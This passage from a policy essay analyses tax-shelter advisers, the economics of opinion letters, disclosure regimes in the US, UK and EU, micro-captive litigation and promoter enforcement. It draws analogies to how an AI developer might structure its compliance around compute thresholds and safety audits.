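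The 160-acre rule is clear. Klepper and colleagues considered how to report existing facts, such as the landlord's roof. A creative adviser instead changes the facts so that a clear rule produces the result the client wants. Larkfield does the same if it trains a successor model with just under 10^26 operations. A regulator who replaces a vague standard with a number may only change the kind of advice that developers buy.

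Regan describes two views of the adviser's duty. An adviser who acts as an advocate may use any arguable interpretation that helps the client, as a lawyer would in court. An adviser who acts as a trustee of the legal system also asks the client to respect the law's purpose. The case for advocacy is stronger than it may look, because a law's purpose can be unclear or contradictory, some laws exist because a competitor lobbied for them, and lawyers have no special authority to decide which purposes deserve respect. But in court, an opponent challenges the advocate's arguments and a judge decides. An adviser works in private, so nobody tests the argument unless an examiner looks at the arrangement.

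### The buyer's calculation

Graetz and colleagues turned the client's decision into a formula. With slightly different symbols, let T be the tax saved, K the expert's fee, p the chance of an audit, and r the chance that an audit ends with the position rejected. F is the penalty, and D is the discount on the penalty for having an opinion letter. A taxpayer whose position fails must pay the tax after all, plus the penalty. Leaving interest aside, the expected gains are:

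- without a letter: T − p × r × (T + F)
- with a letter: T − K − p × r × (T + F − D)

If the letter doesn't affect the chance of an audit, it is worth buying when p × r × D is greater than K.

Suppose a tax position saves a client $100,000. It has a 20 percent chance of being audited and, if audited, a 75 percent chance of being rejected, so the client has a 15 percent chance of losing. A client who loses without an opinion letter repays the $100,000 plus a $20,000 penalty, which makes the expected gain $100,000 − 0.15 × $120,000, or $82,000. A $2,000 opinion letter that removes the penalty raises the expected gain to $83,000. The table shows what happens when an adviser changes only one term.

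| Term | What an adviser can do | Change in the example | New expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax saved (T) | Find a larger deduction | $100,000 to $120,000, same penalty | $100,000 |
| Fee (K) | Reuse one letter for many clients | $2,000 to $1,000 | $84,000 |
| Chance of audit (p) | Make the position less conspicuous | 20% to 10% | $90,500 |
| Chance of rejection (r) | Organize evidence and argue the case | 75% to 50% | $88,000 |
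| Penalty discount (D) | Supply an opinion letter | none to $20,000 | $83,000, up from $82,000 |

The letter is the least valuable of these services in this example, because the client is unlikely to be caught and the penalty is small compared with the tax. It is worth more when the sums are larger. The BLIPS client faced an $800,000 penalty, so a $50,000 letter was worth buying if the chance of losing was above about 6 percent.

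The letter also makes riskier positions worth taking. Suppose the IRS audits everyone who claims the $100,000. Without letters, a taxpayer would claim it if the chance of rejection was below 83 percent. With $2,000 letters on sale, that limit rises to 98 percent. Taxpayers with less than a 10 percent chance of rejection claim the money without a letter, and those between 10 and 98 percent buy one.

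In the model, if lawmakers double the penalty to $40,000 but a letter still removes all of it, nobody gives up the claim. More people buy letters, because a letter is now worth buying at a 5 percent chance of rejection, and the government collects less in penalties. If lawmakers instead keep the penalty at $20,000 and let a letter remove only half of it, the upper limit falls to 89 percent and fewer people buy letters. Graetz and colleagues also found that stricter limits on how risky a position an expert may endorse tend to raise revenue, as long as some taxpayers still use experts and the agency still audits.

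The formula assumes that clients care only about money, but taxpayers also tell researchers that they want an accurate return, and many dread an audit whatever its outcome. Financial terms do still matter. In *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) found that telling households how much they could expect to gain from a tax appeal affected their decisions to appeal, while telling them how many similar households had appealed did not.

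The formula needs one change for AI audits. A taxpayer who loses still has to pay the tax, but a fine under the Illinois law does not recover what a developer saved by not complying. Suppose Larkfield saves $5 million by skipping outside tests it promised to carry out. Even if the state is certain to find out and imposes the maximum $1 million fine for a first violation, Larkfield is $4 million ahead before paying its adviser. A company with $2 billion in revenue would pay little for protection from the fine, but much more to avoid a public report that could drive away customers.

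### Hiring an expert as a signal

In the model of Graetz and colleagues, unlike in the discussion so far, the tax authority can react to the client's choice of expert. Taxpayers with the safest positions do not buy the expert's letter, so an agency that sees one can infer that the position is riskier. Under some conditions the agency audits every return that comes with a letter, and some taxpayers still buy one because they value its protection more than staying unnoticed. The IRS may not learn that a letter exists until it starts an audit, which limits its use of this strategy.

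Graetz and colleagues also describe earlier models that differ on what an agency should infer from a taxpayer's use of a preparer. In one by two of those colleagues, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, taxpayers generally report more income when the preparer controls what goes on the return, and the agency spends less effort checking those returns. When the client and preparer decide jointly, these results generally reverse. In a model by Paul Beck, Jon Davis and Woon-Oh Jung, seeking advice reveals something about the taxpayer's expected liability, but government revenue could rise or fall as a result.

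Among the richest 1 percent of US taxpayers, 90 percent use a paid preparer, according to Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Tax Preparers in Individual Tax Optimization*. Hiring one therefore reveals very little about a taxpayer in this group. Every large AI developer will probably hire audit advisers too, so a regulator would learn more from which adviser a company chose than from whether it hired one.

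### Audit defense

Some experts sell help after the return is filed. This audit defense takes three main forms.

**Paid representation** means that a professional deals with the examiner on the taxpayer's behalf. CPAs, attorneys and IRS-licensed enrolled agents can answer questions, attend meetings, negotiate and appeal. Most chain preparers have traditionally lacked that authority. A representative lowers the chance of rejection in the buyer's formula and also saves the client time and worry, which the formula leaves out.

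**Prepaid audit-defense plans** offer similar help for a fixed fee, usually paid when the taxpayer files. A typical plan covers the professional's work but not any tax or penalty, though some preparers separately promise to reimburse customers for their own mistakes. If representation would cost $3,000 and the chance of an audit is 1 percent, the expected cost is $30. A $50 plan is then poor value on average, but may be worth it to someone who could not easily find $3,000. If everyone pays the same price, aggressive filers get a better deal than careful ones because their returns are more likely to need defending.

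**Tax insurance** pays the additional tax, and often interest, penalties and legal costs, if a specified tax position fails. Insurers usually want a legal opinion first and exclude cases where the client misrepresented the facts.

Insurance can restrain or encourage aggressive positions, depending on how the insurer sets the price. In the $100,000 example, the client with a letter has a 15 percent chance of losing $100,000, so an insurer must charge at least $15,000 to break even. At that price, the policy partly protects the client against being audited. An insurer that assumed an audit was certain would need to charge $75,000, leaving the client only $23,000 after paying for the letter. That insurer would in effect be charging for weak legal arguments, as a good regulator might.

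There is little direct evidence on whether prepaid plans or insurance make taxpayers bolder. Research on representation is indirect because the same expert often prepares the return and defends it. In a random sample of IRS office audits from 1997 and 1998, Peggy Hite and John Hasseldine found fewer adjustments and penalties on CPA-prepared returns than on self-prepared ones. The CPAs may have prepared better returns or argued more effectively, but the comparison can't separate the two. Avivi and colleagues cite another study in which people who used preparers paid larger adjustments after an audit, so professional help does not always reduce what taxpayers owe.

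The case for audit defense is that honest taxpayers also get into trouble. The instructions for the main US individual tax form grew from 52 pages for 1980 to 174 for 2009. The IRS warns in *Quick tips for picking a tax pro* (2026) that taxpayers remain responsible for everything on their return even if someone else prepared it. Examiners also make mistakes, and a person who cannot explain a legitimate deduction may lose it. An AI developer can make the same argument, since an auditor may misunderstand an unfamiliar safety test. Paying someone to explain the test is not evidence of gaming if the explanation is true and the adviser is not paid more for a clean report. The IRS similarly tells taxpayers to avoid preparers who charge a percentage of the refund.

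### Do advisers spread avoidance or accurate information?

An adviser can teach many clients the same way to avoid the rules, or correct the same mistake for all of them. In *Tax Professionals*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues studied 2.5 million Italian taxpayers and found that a person's evasion rose and fell with that of the same professional's other clients. They found evidence that people who want to evade tax choose tolerant professionals, and that professionals pass information among their clients. This information can also encourage compliance. Research in Italy and the United States has found that auditing one client can affect how a preparer's other clients behave.

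Avivi and colleagues had the best data for separating the effect of advisers from that of their clients. They used every US individual tax return from 2011 to 2020 and tracked people who changed preparers. Clients who moved to a preparer with a record of lower tax bills paid less tax, those who made the opposite move paid more, and neither group's income changed systematically at the time. A preparer one standard deviation better at cutting tax lowered a client's effective tax rate by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Preparers who saved their clients more also charged more. After fees, the average saving ranged from nearly $50 for the lowest earners to almost $8,000 for the top 1 percent.

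These savings include deductions that Congress intended people to claim, so they don't measure abuse. But the IRS more often audited the clients of the preparers who cut taxes most. Avivi and colleagues could not tell whether those preparers encouraged evasion or attracted people already inclined to it. In either case, a regulator might reasonably look harder at those preparers' clients, though it would need more evidence before punishing the preparers.

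Even accurate information can reduce compliance. Marchese and Venturini modeled taxpayers who care only about money and misjudge their chance of an audit. In their model, a preparer partly corrects the mistake, so clients who had greatly overestimated the risk become bolder and those who had underestimated it become more careful. The chance of an audit for a US individual is below 1 percent, so telling a nervous client the true odds could encourage a riskier claim.

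AI systems are making such answers cheaper. In *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, Swider ran an experiment in which US taxpayers prepared a return with aggressive advice, cautious advice or none. Those who received advice were told it came from a CPA or an AI system. Advice from either source changed what people reported, and they followed it more readily when it reduced their tax. They relied on the AI less because they thought CPAs had more expertise and were more committed to minimizing their tax. If clients come to trust AI advisers as much as human ones, the fee in the buyer's formula could fall close to zero for routine advice. Sellers would then no longer need wealthy clients to cover the cost of tailoring it.

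## Did forcing disclosure of suspect transactions work?

For the client in the $100,000 example, a lower chance of an audit was worth much more than an opinion letter. Governments have tried to raise that chance by making taxpayers and their advisers report suspicious transactions. The United States had required promoters to register tax shelters with the IRS since 1984, so the rule was already in force when KPMG was selling its shelters. KPMG registered nothing, arguing that the law didn't require it to register any of its products.

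### Why KPMG registered nothing

KPMG staff had considered a different reason for not registering OPIS. On May 26, 1998, Gregg Ritchie, a KPMG tax professional, sent a memo about OPIS to the second most senior official in the firm's tax practice. In the extract printed by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Ritchie assumed that OPIS met the legal definition of a tax shelter but recommended that KPMG not register it.

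Ritchie compared the fee from an average sale, $360,000, with the largest penalty he thought KPMG could face for not registering it, $31,000. Even if the IRS penalized every sale, KPMG would keep $329,000 per sale, or 91 percent of the fee. Leaving aside KPMG's other costs, registering would have earned it more only if doing so drove away fewer than about one buyer in twelve.

Ritchie expected registration to drive away far more. As far as he knew, none of KPMG's competitors registered the products they sold to individuals, so a firm that obeyed the rule alone would lose its customers to firms that didn't. He also thought KPMG might pay less than $31,000, because Presidio would have to share the penalty, the bank and the law firm might too, and the IRS could waive it if KPMG had reasonable cause. IRS employees had also told KPMG informally that they received few registrations and had no staff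 to pursue the matter.

His estimate of the fees was accurate. KPMG earned about $28 million in fees from 79 OPIS deals, or $354,000 each. At $31,000 a deal, the penalties on all of them would have come to $2.4 million.

Some people at KPMG disagreed with Ritchie. DeLap, KPMG's head of risk, told investigators that he had recommended registering both OPIS and BLIPS, and that the head of the tax practice overruled him each time. In an email that same month, another employee suggested that if KPMG ever started registering products, it could set up a separate company to do so and keep its own name off the forms.

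### The rules after 2000

The IRS opened an Office of Tax Shelter Analysis in February 2000 to coordinate its work on shelters and began publishing notices that identified particular schemes. Regulations that took effect in February 2003 widened the duty to disclose. Congress then rewrote the penalties in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004.

The new rules depended less on whether a promoter admitted to selling a tax shelter. They applied to "reportable transactions", which in 2003 fell into six categories:

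- **Listed transactions**, which are the same as, or substantially similar to, one that the IRS has formally identified as tax avoidance.
- Deals that an adviser offers on condition that the client keeps them confidential.
- Deals that come with contractual protection for the investor, such as a refund of fees if the tax benefit fails.
- Deals that produce tax losses above a set amount.
- Deals that produce a tax benefit from an asset the taxpayer held only briefly.
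- Deals that create a gap of more than $10 million between a company's financial accounts and its tax accounts.

The IRS later dropped the last two. It also added **transactions of interest**, which it thinks may be abusive but doesn't yet know enough about to list. This category covers deals entered into since November 2, 2006, according to Freeman Law's *What are Tax Shelter Penalties?*. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax consulting firm permitted to challenge final micro-captive reporting regulations* (2025) explains that the IRS presumes a taxpayer in a listed transaction was trying to avoid tax, but makes no such presumption about a transaction of interest.

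Both the taxpayer and the advisor have to report a suspect deal. The taxpayer attaches Form 8886 to the tax return every year and, in the first year, sends a copy to the Office of Tax Shelter Analysis. A "material advisor", meaning someone who gives tax advice on a reportable transaction for more than a minimum fee, files Form 8918. The advisor must also keep a list of clients and hand it over within 20 business days if the IRS asks. The IRS should be able to trace a deal from one taxpayer to the advisor and then to all the advisor's other clients.

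The main penalties for failing to report, as they now stand, are as follows.

| Failure | Reportable but not listed | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer does not disclose | 75% of the tax saved, up to $50,000 ($10,000 for an individual) | 75% of the tax saved, up to $200,000 ($100,000 for an individual) |
| Advisor files no form, or a false or incomplete one | $50,000 | $200,000 or half the income from the advice, whichever is greater; three-quarters instead of half if intentional |
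| Advisor is late with the client list | $10,000 a day | $10,000 a day |

Hiding a deal also makes losing a dispute more expensive. A taxpayer who understates tax through a reportable transaction may owe a penalty of 20 percent of the understatement, or 30 percent if the transaction wasn't disclosed. The IRS normally has three years to assess more tax, but for an undisclosed listed transaction the period stays open until a year after the taxpayer or the advisor discloses it.

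### Would disclosure have paid for KPMG?

Suppose the current penalties had applied to OPIS. The answer depends mostly on whether the IRS had already listed it.

| Rule | Penalty for hiding all 79 OPIS deals | Share of $28 million in fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 rule, at Ritchie's maximum | $2.4 million | 9% |
| Current rule, not listed, one missing form | $50,000 | 0.2% |
| Current rule, not listed, one missing form per deal | $3.95 million | 14% |
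| Current rule, listed | $14 million | 50% |
| Current rule, listed and intentional | $21 million | 75% |

OPIS would probably have been reportable even before it was listed, because of the size of its losses. But under the Internal Revenue Code, the advisor pays a penalty for each missing form, not for each client. If one form could have covered the whole product, the penalty for hiding it would have been $50,000, much less than Ritchie feared in 1998. Losing a single sale would have cost KPMG seven times as much. Even if each deal had needed its own form, KPMG would have kept 86 percent of its fees after paying the penalties.

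A listed product is different because Ritchie's memo would have been strong evidence of intent, so KPMG could have lost three-quarters of its fees. If the chance of being caught was one in five, the expected penalty would have been 15 percent of fees, and KPMG would have done better to disclose only if that drove away fewer than 15 percent of its buyers. If it was certain to be caught, it would have done better to disclose as long as it kept more than a quarter of them. But few people would buy a scheme that the IRS had publicly identified as tax avoidance and that they had to report on their own returns, so KPMG would more likely have stopped selling it.

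The buyer also risks more if the transaction is listed. For the BLIPS client who saved $4 million, the penalty for leaving out the form would have been at most $10,000 if the transaction was reportable but not listed, and $100,000 if it was listed. If the IRS also won the dispute, the understatement penalty would have been $1.2 million instead of $800,000.

The large penalties therefore depend on the IRS finding a scheme in time. It listed OPIS only after KPMG had stopped selling it. (Congress also raised the penalty for knowingly false statements about a shelter's tax benefits, from at most $1,000 for each scheme to half the promoter's income from it. A promoter can owe that penalty even after disclosing the scheme.)

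### What the IRS did with the disclosures

Large firms' mass marketing of shelters declined. Current and former IRS officials and other tax experts interviewed for GAO's *Abusive Tax Avoidance Transactions* (2011) agreed on the decline but not on its size. One described the battle as "more won than not". But the decline came soon after KPMG had admitted to a crime and a large law firm had closed, so disclosure rules may explain only part of it. No good measurement of the change exists. The IRS estimated that 11,000 to 15,000 promoters and about a million tax returns were involved in abusive schemes of all kinds in 2004, and it had no plans to update the figures.

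The number of forms that taxpayers filed shows what kinds of transactions the rules brought in.

| Transactions disclosed by taxpayers | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 6,139 | 1,348 | 1,293 |
| Losses, not listed | 88,371 | 50,782 | 88,582 |
| Other, not listed | 6,283 | 712 | 292 |
| Total | 100,793 | 52,842 | 90,167 |

Disclosures of listed transactions fell by 78 percent in a year, but the drop isn't clear evidence that forcing disclosure worked. At least some of it came from a change in counting, because in 2008 the IRS began combining multiple disclosures from the same taxpayer into one. And a taxpayer who stopped disclosing may have given up the shelter or started hiding it.

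Over the three years, 93 percent of the disclosures concerned ordinary loss transactions, most of which the IRS did not regard as avoidance. Tax practitioners told GAO in 2009 that the recession could push many taxpayers over the loss threshold, and the number of loss disclosures rose that year. A company that loses heavily in a bad year has to file the same form as one that buys an artificial loss, and the IRS has to tell them apart.

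The IRS rarely checked whether disclosure forms were complete. Taxpayers filed more than 325,000 of them for 2006 through 2009, and it reviewed about a tenth. It wrote to 177 taxpayers whose forms seemed incomplete, but 111 of them had either filed a complete form or not needed to file. The IRS also could not confirm that it was receiving every required form. GAO found 668 partnerships and small corporations that reported on their 2007 returns that they had filed an advisor's form or needed to, but only about 5 percent of them appeared in the IRS's database of advisors. Officials suspected that the rest had misread the question on the return.

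The client lists were supposed to be the most powerful part of the system, because a single list could identify every buyer of a shelter. Advisors filed 2,024 disclosure forms from 2006 through 2009. After reviewing them, the Office of Tax Shelter Analysis asked for 23 client lists. Its officials believed it had asked for none in the previous three years. In 2008 and 2009 it received 11 lists, all on time, so advisors were apparently willing to comply when asked.

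The IRS used the new penalties but had trouble collecting them. In fiscal years 2005 through 2009, it assessed 26 penalties totaling $190.7 million against material advisors for failing to disclose. It later canceled $111.2 million of that and collected $42.9 million. It also assessed $6.5 million for missing or late client lists and collected $25,156. It assessed 430 penalties totaling $65.6 million against taxpayers and collected $13.7 million.

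The taxpayer penalties led to a backlash. Under the 2004 law, a business that failed to disclose a listed transaction owed a flat $200,000, so many small businesses received penalties larger than their tax savings. In 2010 Congress tied the penalty to the tax saved and applied the change to penalties assessed since the start of 2007. The IRS had to adjust about 1,000 cases. TIGTA, the inspector general for tax administration, reviewed 114 of the taxpayer penalties and found that many of the files were incomplete or lacked sufficient evidence.

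It is hard to tell how much tax these disclosures brought in. Over five years, IRS examiners recommended $42.4 billion in additional tax on 9,400 large-business returns with suspected shelters. Taxpayers disputed about 84 percent of it. The IRS did not record how much of the total came from shelters rather than from other problems on the same returns, or how much it collected. Its divisions also used different methods to report what they found when they examined disclosed transactions, so the office that received the disclosures could not tell how useful they had been.

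I think the rules probably made it riskier for large, well-known firms to sell a listed scheme to many clients. There is much less evidence that the IRS used the disclosures to discover new schemes.

### Designing around the categories

KPMG had treated disclosure as a design problem even under the old rules. In its 2001 plan for new products, it described one that would halve a client's tax rate by turning ordinary income into capital gains. It called registration, and its effect on the product, the "most significant open issue".

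The phrase "substantially similar" makes it harder to escape a listing through small changes. The BLIPS notice, for instance, also ended sales of the product that replaced BLIPS. But a promoter can still change the product enough to fall outside the notice, or change the customer or the seller. Experts described all three changes to GAO. As large firms withdrew, smaller ones sold schemes that were more international and more closely tailored to the buyer. Some tax preparers instead put small false deductions or credits on many clients' returns.

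Many of the smaller sellers fall outside the strictest rules because they charge less than the minimum fee or sell something that isn't reportable. The IRS can still ask them for client lists, but the penalty for lateness does not apply. GAO collected figures on 54 such requests from 14 IRS agents. Sellers answered 13 within 20 business days and another 22 after an average of seven months. The other 19 lists had not arrived. Material advisors, by contrast, delivered 11 lists on time, though the sample of 54 requests is too small and unrepresentative to give a general rate.

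Tax-exempt organizations are another weak point. SC2 depended on pension funds that temporarily held a company's shares. Such organizations now have their own form for reporting prohibited transactions, but GAO's *Tax-Law Enforcement* found that few filed it and that the IRS had not assessed the risk of improper filing.

### Disclosure in Britain and the European Union

In 2004, the United Kingdom began requiring promoters to disclose their schemes to the tax authority. The authority gives each scheme a reference number, which clients put on their tax returns. This lets the authority link each client to a scheme without requesting a client list.

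The European Union followed in 2018 with DAC6, an amendment to its Directive on Administrative Cooperation. Advisers, or in some cases taxpayers, must report cross-border arrangements that have certain "hallmarks", normally within 30 days. National tax authorities then share the reports. Some hallmarks describe a particular tax technique. The generic ones, called Category A, describe how advisers sell an arrangement: the client has to keep it confidential, the fee depends on the tax saved, or the documents are largely standardized. These generic hallmarks closely match the signs of a compliance-optimization industry, and officials can in principle use them to spot a new scheme before they understand how it works.

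The EU has had some of the same trouble as the United States. According to the European Commission, an early evaluation of the directive found that the amount of data tax authorities received was growing faster than their ability to manage it. The Commission's second evaluation, published in November 2025 and covering 2018 to 2023, found that the quality of DAC6 disclosures was inconsistent, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Much of the information arrived as free text, which made it hard to match with other records, and the form had no compulsory field for the non-EU countries involved. Member states also applied the rules unevenly, and their penalties under the wider directive varied greatly, according to PwC.

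Advisers also reported too much. Grant Thornton Ireland describes "defensive filings" as a consistent concern since DAC6 began. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an arrangement is reportable, and the penalty for wrongly failing to report is €50,000. Not reporting then has an expected cost of €2,500. If a report costs €1,000 to prepare and there is no penalty for an unnecessary one, the company should file, even though the report will almost certainly be useless. Over-reporting would be less of a problem for an Illinois official, because a few frontier developers could not produce enough reports to overwhelm an office with even a small expert staff.

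In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) proposed to narrow the rules. About 3,000 multinational groups would no longer have to report cross-border arrangements, because they are already subject to the 15 percent global minimum tax. Everyone else would have 90 days to report instead of 30, and the Category A hallmarks would disappear, according to IBFD's *European Commission Adopts Tax Simplification Package*. The deadline would start only when a client put an arrangement into effect, which would give officials less warning. Member states must agree unanimously, and Forvis Mazars' *EU tax simplification package unveiled* says the changes are unlikely to apply before 2027.

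The savings are uncertain. Arthur Cox (2026), another law firm, gives an estimate of €300 million a year from exempting the large groups. But according to PwC, the evaluation put the entire directive's cost to businesses at about €604 million a year, of which €550 million came from a different part, DAC2. That leaves only about €54 million for everything else, including DAC6, so the two estimates must cover different costs.

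The proposal would remove the hallmarks best suited to catching mass-marketed products. That may be reasonable if most reports under them were defensive, but officials would then rely more on reports of techniques they already recognize.

### The courts and micro-captive insurance

For years the IRS could list a scheme just by publishing a notice. Two lawsuits, one over micro-captive insurance, have made listing much slower.

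A micro-captive is a small insurance company that usually belongs to the owner of the business it insures. Suppose a business pays its owner's micro-captive $1 million a year in premiums. The business deducts the $1 million, and the insurer pays tax only on its investment income if its premiums stay below a limit ($2.9 million for 2026). If there are few claims, the owner has moved $1 million a year out of taxable income and still controls the money. Some of these companies provide real insurance against risks that are expensive to cover elsewhere. Others charge far too much for coverage against implausible events.

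In 2016 the IRS issued a notice that made certain micro-captives transactions of interest. CIC Services, a Tennessee company that helps businesses set up and run captive insurers, sued. It argued that the IRS had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires an agency to invite public comments before making a binding rule. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *District court upholds final microcaptive reporting regulations*, two lower courts held that a statute barring suits to block tax collection applied to this one. In 2021 the Supreme Court disagreed, which meant that advisers could challenge a reporting rule without first breaking it and risking a penalty. The following year, the trial court struck down the notice because the IRS had not asked for comments and had not assembled enough evidence.

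In March 2022, a federal appeals court in *Mann Construction v. United States* set aside a 2007 notice that had listed certain employee-benefit trusts holding life insurance. The reason was again that the IRS had not asked for comments. Other notices issued the same way became open to the same challenge.

The IRS responded by issuing formal regulations. It proposed rules for micro-captives in 2023, received more than 100 comments, and published the final version on January 14, 2025, almost ten years after it first warned the public about captives. KPMG sold BLIPS for only about a year. A promoter who replaced products that quickly could retire each one before the IRS finished listing it.

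The 2025 rules use three tests for a micro-captive that claims the tax break:

- **Ownership.** The insured business, its owners or related parties hold at least 20 percent of the captive.
- **Financing.** The captive has passed money back to them, for example as a loan, without creating taxable income.
- **Losses.** Over the last ten years, claims and related expenses were low compared with the premiums, after subtracting any dividends to policyholders.

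A captive is a listed transaction if it meets all three tests, with the loss limit set at 30 percent of premiums. It is a transaction of interest if it meets the ownership test and either of the other two, with the loss limit raised to 60 percent.

An adviser can try to design around these numbers, but doing so is expensive. Suppose a captive has collected $10 million over ten years and paid $2 million in claims, a ratio of 20 percent. To get above 30 percent, it could return $3.5 million to the business as dividends, leaving $2 million in claims against $6.5 million in premiums. The business would normally have to count the dividends as income, so it would lose much of the tax benefit. A developer that uses distillation to get below the Illinois compute threshold may give up much less.

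Three federal trial courts ruled on the 2025 regulations in 2026. On March 5, a court in eastern Tennessee upheld both designations in a second case brought by CIC Services. It reasoned that owners could still claim the tax break and only had to report what they were doing. It also recognized that the rules might catch some genuine insurers, but found this acceptable because the IRS had explained how each test helps identify avoidance.

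On April 15, in *Drake Plastics*, a court in southern Texas upheld the designation of micro-captives as transactions of interest but struck down their designation as listed transactions. The court found that the IRS had not shown that the transactions covered by the listing were mostly tax avoidance, according to Insurance Business' *IRS microcaptive rule faces renewed legal challenge in 6th Circuit*. *Texas Court Partially Strikes IRS Micro-Captive Rule* (2026) reports that the court delayed its decision from taking effect until May 1 to avoid confusing people during the tax filing season. According to the law firm Flaster Greenberg, no micro-captive counts as a listed transaction unless an appeals court reverses the decision.

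In June a court in northern Texas also upheld the rule on transactions of interest, in a case brought by Ryan, a tax consulting firm. According to *Federal Court Upholds IRS Micro-Captive Transactions of Interest Rule*, the court treated the dispute over the listing rule as moot because the *Drake Plastics* court had already struck that rule down.

CIC Services has appealed to the Sixth Circuit and filed its opening brief on June 11, according to *CIC Services Appeals IRS Micro-Captive Rule to Sixth Circuit* (2026). Both sides have appealed the *Drake Plastics* decision to the Fifth Circuit, according to Mealey's *IRS Cross-Appeals Ruling That Vacated Microcaptive Listed Transaction Rule* (2026). Neither appeals court appears to have ruled yet. Advisers have been prominent in this litigation. CIC Services and Ryan sued in their own names, and a captive manager joined the *Drake Plastics*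 case. Such firms have good reason to pay for a lawsuit because they have their own reporting duties and a victory would protect their business with many clients at once.

All three courts let the IRS require disclosure of micro-captives that may be abusive. The courts disagreed about how much the IRS must prove before it lists them as tax avoidance. If the *Drake Plastics* approach survives, the IRS may have to collect disclosures first and use them as evidence for a later listing. In the meantime, an adviser who hides a transaction of interest faces a penalty of only $50,000 per missing form.

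## What else did tax authorities do about promoters and advisers?

Disclosure can help a tax authority find shelters, but the client keeps the tax benefit until someone challenges it. In the US market for conservation easements, sales kept growing for years after the IRS listed the product. Authorities have also tried to defeat shelters in court, raise the standard of opinion letters, find buyers through their advisers, and stop promoters from selling shelters.

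### Judging a deal by its substance

Under the economic substance doctrine, US courts have long denied tax benefits to transactions that follow the wording of the tax code but achieve nothing except a tax saving. Courts used to apply the doctrine differently, and some required only a real prospect of profit or a business purpose. In March 2010 Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code and required both. The deal must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A taxpayer who relies on the chance of a profit must show that the expected profit was substantial compared with the tax benefit. BLIPS would probably have failed under these rules, since its buyers had almost no chance of a profit.

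Congress added a strict penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. It applies even if the taxpayer has an opinion letter. For the BLIPS client, the 20 percent penalty lowers the chance of being caught at which the shelter breaks even from 65 to 54 percent, and the 40 percent penalty lowers it to 46 percent. The deal still looks attractive to a client who expects the IRS to miss the shelter.

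The IRS used the new law cautiously. In 2011 it told examiners to get a senior executive's approval before applying the doctrine, and it dropped that requirement only in 2022.

The United Kingdom enacted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013 and added a 60 percent penalty in 2016. The rule applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. This demanding test protects ordinary tax planning, but HMRC must still challenge many aggressive schemes under other laws.

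### Stricter rules for opinion letters

The Treasury regulates the lawyers and accountants who represent taxpayers before the IRS through rules called Circular 230. In December 2004 it adopted strict new standards for "covered opinions", which took effect the following June. According to *Circular Argument* (Hodaszy 2010), the writer of such an opinion had to make reasonable efforts to establish the facts. The writer could not assume that a deal had a business purpose or might make a profit, or rely on a client's statement that the writer should have known was wrong. KPMG's BLIPS letters had relied on client statements of this kind, which KPMG had drafted itself.

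Lawyers' organizations had asked for rules of this kind, even though many individual tax lawyers had profited from shelters. In *Sheltering Lawyers*, Rostain found that the organized tax bar supported wider disclosure, higher penalties and due diligence for opinion writers, and that one part of it even supported strict liability for abusive shelters. Rostain argues that these positions served elite tax lawyers' long-term interest in status, because shelters depended on literal readings of the tax code and devalued the lawyers' expertise in its purposes. It fits this explanation that the bar resisted writing the economic substance doctrine into law on the grounds that separating real business from pure tax planning took case-by-case judgment.

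The covered-opinion rules were too broad. They applied to emails as well as formal letters, and to many arrangements for which avoiding tax was only "a significant purpose". Hodaszy pointed out that this definition had no exception for tax benefits that Congress intended people to claim, so a lawyer who sent a client a few lines about an ordinary tax break might have had to research and write a full opinion.

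In many cases the lawyer could avoid this by adding a disclaimer that the client could not use the advice as protection against penalties. Firms began adding it automatically to almost every email, including those unrelated to tax. The Treasury withdrew the rules in June 2014, citing the spread of unnecessary disclaimers, and replaced them with a general duty to base written advice on reasonable facts and assumptions.

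Hodaszy had proposed a different solution. He agreed that the rules burdened legitimate advice, but he wanted the Treasury to limit them to tax shelters and then remove the option of a disclaimer. He thought the rules had turned advisers into gatekeepers who kept clients out of abusive deals. He also warned that the strict penalty of 2010 might weaken this role. A client who gets no protection from a letter has less reason to ask for one, and so may never hear an honest adviser's objections.

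### Finding the clients

The IRS can issue a summons for a promoter's client list. If it does not know the clients' names, it needs a federal judge to approve the request, known as a John Doe summons. Clients of the accounting firm BDO Seidman tried to keep their names secret, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2003, reasoning that people who bought potentially abusive shelters could not expect confidentiality when the law required promoters to keep lists of buyers. In 2004, courts ordered the law firms Jenkens & Gilchrist and Sidley Austin Brown & Wood to identify clients.

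In May 2004 the IRS offered a settlement to buyers of "Son of Boss" shelters, a family that included BLIPS, and gave them about six weeks to decide. They had to give up the whole artificial loss, pay the tax with interest and, in most cases, pay a penalty of 10 or 20 percent. In return they could deduct at least part of what the shelter had cost them. By March 2005 the IRS had collected $3.2 billion from more than 1,100 people, an average of nearly $3 million each. These buyers had good reason to settle, because the IRS already had many of their names and KPMG was under criminal investigation.

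### Stopping the seller

The US Justice Department can ask a court to ban someone from promoting a shelter. It has obtained hundreds of these injunctions against promoters and tax preparers, but each one requires a lawsuit, and a promoter can often keep selling while the case continues.

HMRC can act faster by issuing a stop notice, which orders a promoter to stop promoting a particular scheme and takes effect as soon as the promoter receives it. The first notice on HMRC's published list dates from December 2022, and by October 2025 the list had reached number 51. HMRC also warns potential customers by publishing names. By May 2025 it had named 155 schemes and 150 promoters, 32 of them under stop notices.

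HMRC fined Countrywide Partners £1 million for breaching a stop notice. The company ran a scheme that paid contractors the minimum wage as salary and the rest as loans, and it kept a 15 percent fee. After receiving the notice in December 2022, it continued to run the scheme for existing users until February 2024 and earned about £480,000 from it. The fine was £100,000 plus £5,000 for each of 180 users. The company argued that it was only winding down and that a lawyer had told it this was allowed, but the tribunal rejected both arguments (Singh, 2026, *Tribunal upholds £1m penalty for breach of a stop notice*). The company had obtained the legal opinion about nine months after the notice, and the opinion did not consider the statute's definition of a promoter.

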